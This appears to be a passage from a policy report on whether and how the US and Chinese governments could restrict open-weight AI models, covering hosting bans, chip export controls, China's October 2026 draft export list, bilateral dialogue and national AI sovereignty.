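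If it had the legal authority, the US government could order Hugging Face, an American company, to take down a model. It could also order Amazon, Google and Microsoft to stop offering the model as a ready-made service, including from their data centres abroad. It is harder to stop a customer who rents servers and loads a private copy, because cloud companies don't usually inspect what their customers run. Hugging Face can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its digital fingerprint, but fine-tuning or compressing the model changes the fingerprint. An order against the Qwen model family would also have to specify what happens to its 170,000 derivatives.

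Officials have far fewer options when a model fits on a laptop. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes and downloads in about half a minute. Its user needs no cloud company or special hardware. Hedlin cites Meta's Muse Glimmer as a model that runs on a personal device. A rule for models this small has to apply to the developer, before publication. Small models are much weaker than Kimi K3 today, but better training methods and distillation may in time give them dangerous abilities too.

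| How people get or run the model | Whom the US could order to act | Who could still use it |
|---|---|---|
| Download it from an American site | Hugging Face | People who use foreign sites, file sharing or saved copies |
| Pay a company that hosts it | American hosts and cloud companies | Customers of foreign hosts |
| Rent servers and load a private copy | American cloud companies, if they check their customers | Customers of foreign clouds, and those who lie about their purpose |
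| Run it on their own large servers | Owners in the United States whom officials can identify | Owners abroad |
| Run it on a laptop | Almost nobody | Nearly everyone who has a copy |

### Would orders to hosts work well enough?

The AI reporter Tony Peng objects that a US ban would keep models only from legitimate American users, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy thinks rules would work, because most people depend on Hugging Face or a large American cloud. The R Street Institute raises a doubt similar to Peng's, asking whether restricting access to one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily.

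Peng is right about a ransomware gang outside the United States, which could download the files from a Chinese site, rent foreign servers for perhaps $48 an hour and continue its attacks. An amateur in Ohio would have to find the files, set up the servers and pay a foreign company, and might give up or leave a trace at any of these steps. A ban on hosting the files would therefore reduce the number of attackers but do little to weaken the best ones.

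Such a ban could also harm defenders. The open model that Hugging Face used to contain the July attack was Chinese, according to ComplexDiscovery. If a ban had covered that model, the company would have needed an exemption or a suitable American replacement.

Hosts may be more useful for enforcing testing requirements than bans. A law could forbid American sites to list a model with more than 100 billion weights until its developer had submitted test results. Models of that size account for about 1 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, so the rule would not affect most users. It would not cover small distilled models, and it would raise some of the same free-speech questions as a licence for developers.

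Moonshot could respond by publishing only on Chinese sites, but it would lose much of what it gains from open release. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, quote Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.AI, on why his company changed its mind about openness. He said publishing a model makes a company famous and later brings in paying customers, and that a Chinese company has to be open to get into the American market. A developer with those motives has good reason to supply a test report.

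The EU's experience is less encouraging. The AI Act already covers foreign developers, yet only one Chinese provider seemed to have published a training-data summary by early August. The Commission had only just gained the power to enforce the rules, so compliance may have improved since. But a law that covers foreign developers also needs a regulator willing to cut off their access to the market if they don't comply.

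### The American debate over Chinese models

The US government has so far threatened Chinese open-weight developers more than it has acted against them. On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 in a covert, industrial-scale operation. He also alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. According to ComplexDiscovery, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies or put them on the Entity List if their distillation amounted to theft.

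A Moonshot executive had denied distillation the day before. Several AI researchers also doubted that the time between Fable 5's public release and Kimi K3's completion was long enough for distillation on that scale. Nearly 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, wrote to President Trump to oppose a ban on Chinese open models. They argued that a ban would raise costs for small companies and entrench a few large American providers.

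According to ComplexDiscovery, the two measures Bessent mentioned would work differently. Sanctions could restrict Americans' transactions with Moonshot. An Entity List designation mainly restricts what others may send to the listed company, so it would directly affect Moonshot's purchases of American technology more than Americans' downloads of its models. Cautious businesses might stop using the models anyway. Neither measure would delete the copies people already had.

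By mid-October 2026 the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou 2026). The Commerce Department had considered listing several Chinese laboratories in 2025, but officials halted the plan. The White House also backed away from new curbs in the summer of 2026. MacCarthy, writing that August, understood the exemption from the White House's voluntary safety review to cover Chinese open models as well as American ones. Anthropic had meanwhile made distillation harder by preventing users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which had been a way to extract the model's reasoning.

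The clearest federal action came later that month, when the government ordered civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The order may protect government data, but it doesn't stop a criminal from using a downloaded model. The State Department also sanctioned five Chinese companies that week. That case concerned trade secrets that a former engineer stole from Google, not open weights, according to the Associated Press story *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026).

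### Chips as an indirect lever

A government that can't stop a foreign company from publishing a model may still be able to make the company's next one harder to train. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent as much computing power as the United States, which put it about two years behind. He also said it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

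Some Chinese developers have made up part of the shortage by using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months or so to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). American laboratories are also restricting distillation, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both restrictions as a threat to methods that Chinese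 developers have long relied on.

The effect on the lag would be noticeable but limited. Suppose each major Moonshot release matches the best closed models of three months earlier. If it releases a model every six months, its newest model is between three and nine months behind, or six on average. If it releases one every 12 months, the range is three to 15 months, or nine on average. The lag would grow if scarce chips also made each model weaker, and shrink if another developer published a model between Moonshot's releases.

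Better training methods would also make up for some of the lost chips. If the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a developer that loses half its computing can reach the same ability less than five months later.

Chip controls slow the development of harmless models as much as dangerous ones. Webster points out that Chinese developers struggle to both serve their users and train the next model with the few chips they have. Publishing the weights lets other companies do some of the serving. Tighter controls could therefore lead to fewer Chinese models but give developers more reason to publish the ones they make.

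The Commerce Department could use the licences to bargain, for example by allowing remote access for a developer that agreed to have its models tested before publication. Controls that slow Chinese AI in general would then give developers a reason to release models more safely, although officials who see the controls mainly as a way to stay ahead of China might not want to relax them.

### What China requires of its own developers

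China already regulates AI companies closely, but mostly to control the services they offer at home. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public may have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Webster describes the rules on political censorship and monitoring as unusually well developed. Weights that people abroad download and run themselves fall largely outside this system.

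Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Webster infers that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

#### How to read Xi's speech

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control, and hasn't decided how to balance them. Webster disagrees with some observers who took Xi's call as a decision in favour of open weights whatever the risks. Xi's next point was about security and control, and he ended by asking for better safeguards against losing control of AI. The phrase about openness also goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed.

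He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely cause. If he is right, new restrictions have become more likely since his article appeared in August, because open models have become better at hacking.

Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards tiered rules that are stricter for more sensitive models. Chen Bing, a professor at Nankai University, proposed such a scheme at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Under it, developers of ordinary open models would file information with a regulator, frontier models would face security assessments and export controls, and models that bear on national security would normally stay private. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid publishing weights that could help someone make components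 of biological or chemical weapons.

China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to consider curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The options, which are still proposals, included barring public release.

#### The October draft

On 16 October, 商务部 (2026), China's commerce ministry, proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The thresholds for large models resemble several discussed earlier. According to the journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft restricts the core technology of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

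- It took at least 10^26 operations to train, the same threshold as in California.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Kimi K3 meets the second condition. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and doesn't meet it, but 荣 places the model in the global top ten. The controls would still hardly affect either model, because the draft exempts technology already made public through open release. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion weights, but it is closed, so the exemption doesn't cover it.

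The draft is also lenient towards future open releases. The Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote a ministry spokesperson as saying that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, so companies could export almost as soon as they filed. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export, but providing access through an app or programming interface wouldn't. A Chinese company could therefore find it easier to publish its weights than to give them privately to one foreign customer.

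Hacking may be an exception. The draft would restrict technology for finding software flaws with AI and prohibit the export of AI-driven technology for generating malicious code. A model like GLM-5.3 does both, finding flaws and writing working exploits. If officials put a later version in the prohibited category, its developer presumably couldn't get an automatic licence. The draft could then stop some of the releases that worry Western governments most.

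Safety is only one of the ministry's aims. In the fuller interview in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the spokesperson said officials would remove technologies from the list once they were no longer advanced. That policy suits protecting a commercial lead better than preventing harm. The draft would also prohibit exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

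Public consultation closed on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register certain transfers, including licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, with the ministry beforehand. Moonshot published the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November, so the interim rule didn't prevent a major open release. Whether Moonshot had to register the release is unconfirmed.

### What the two governments have agreed

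The United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. None of these steps commits them to testing models before release.

The incident channel could still help with open models. If American investigators traced an attack to an altered copy of a Chinese model, they could use the channel to alert the Chinese government, which could contact the developer. The developer couldn't recall the copy, but it could warn known users and test its next model for the same problem.

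MacCarthy thinks American and Chinese police could cooperate on AI if the common interest is clear, narrow and technical. He notes that they already work together against child pornography networks and online scam centres. He would also require any model sold in the United States to comply with US safety rules. He argues that by exempting open models from its review, Washington gives up a concession it could have traded for Chinese cooperation.

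Biological weapons are the most promising subject for a narrow agreement. Huang's proposed ban is close to what many American supporters of testing want, and neither government gains if a terrorist starts a pandemic. Each government could test its own developers' models and block the release of any that gave serious help with a weapon. Open weights would make such an agreement unusually easy to check, because each side could download the other's models and repeat the tests. But they would discover a violation only after the dangerous model was public, and they would first have to agree on what counts as serious help.

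Agreements among more countries are vaguer. In July, 21 Asia-Pacific economies, including the United States and China, endorsed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to theCUBE Research. That phrase doesn't commit them to a particular test. Özcan and colleagues compared the EU, the United States, China, Britain and international forums, and found no common standard for deciding when a developer should publish advanced weights.

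### What other countries would lose

Many governments value open models for AI sovereignty, their term for the ability to use and control AI without depending on a foreign supplier. The US export order of June 2026 showed the risk of such dependence when Anthropic's customers in allied countries lost access too. A German hospital that runs an open model on its own servers can't lose access to it through an export order.

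Many national AI projects also build on open weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts 50 government-backed language model projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclose how they build their models, 23 start from open weights that somebody else published, including four that also train models from scratch. The other 17 only train from scratch. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen.

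Companies that publish weights use sovereignty as a selling point. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection AI warns that three providers account for about 88 percent of the AI that American enterprises use through APIs. Reflection would gain if governments acted on his warning, but the concentration is a real risk for the three providers' customers.

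A country with its own copy of the weights can still depend on foreign technology. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's earlier expansion in telecoms, when cheap equipment led countries to rely on Chinese technology. A government that adopts Qwen may later buy Alibaba's cloud services or Chinese chips that work well with it. The CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* similarly argues that much of the leading companies' advantage now comes from the services and tools around a model. Still, a country that dislikes a cloud provider can move its copy elsewhere, which it can't do with a closed model.

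The larger worry is that developers will stop releasing new open-weight models. Vivek Chilukuri, in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, reads the October draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. If Washington and Beijing both restricted their best models, other countries would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but their national models would fall further behind with every closed release, and they would have to pay American or Chinese companies for anything better.

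Most language, education and health projects don't need a model that can help design a virus. These countries would therefore lose much less from a rule that blocked only the few models that failed a biology test than from a ban on all models above a certain size, or from export controls meant to protect a national lead.

Countries could also reduce the risk by training their own open models. Mistral already trains open models in France. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware that would give middle powers an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers. The third stack would work only if enough middle powers agreed on common standards and pooled their purchasing power. Such a group could also require safety tests for the models it bought, which would give Chinese and American developers another reason to run those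 tests.
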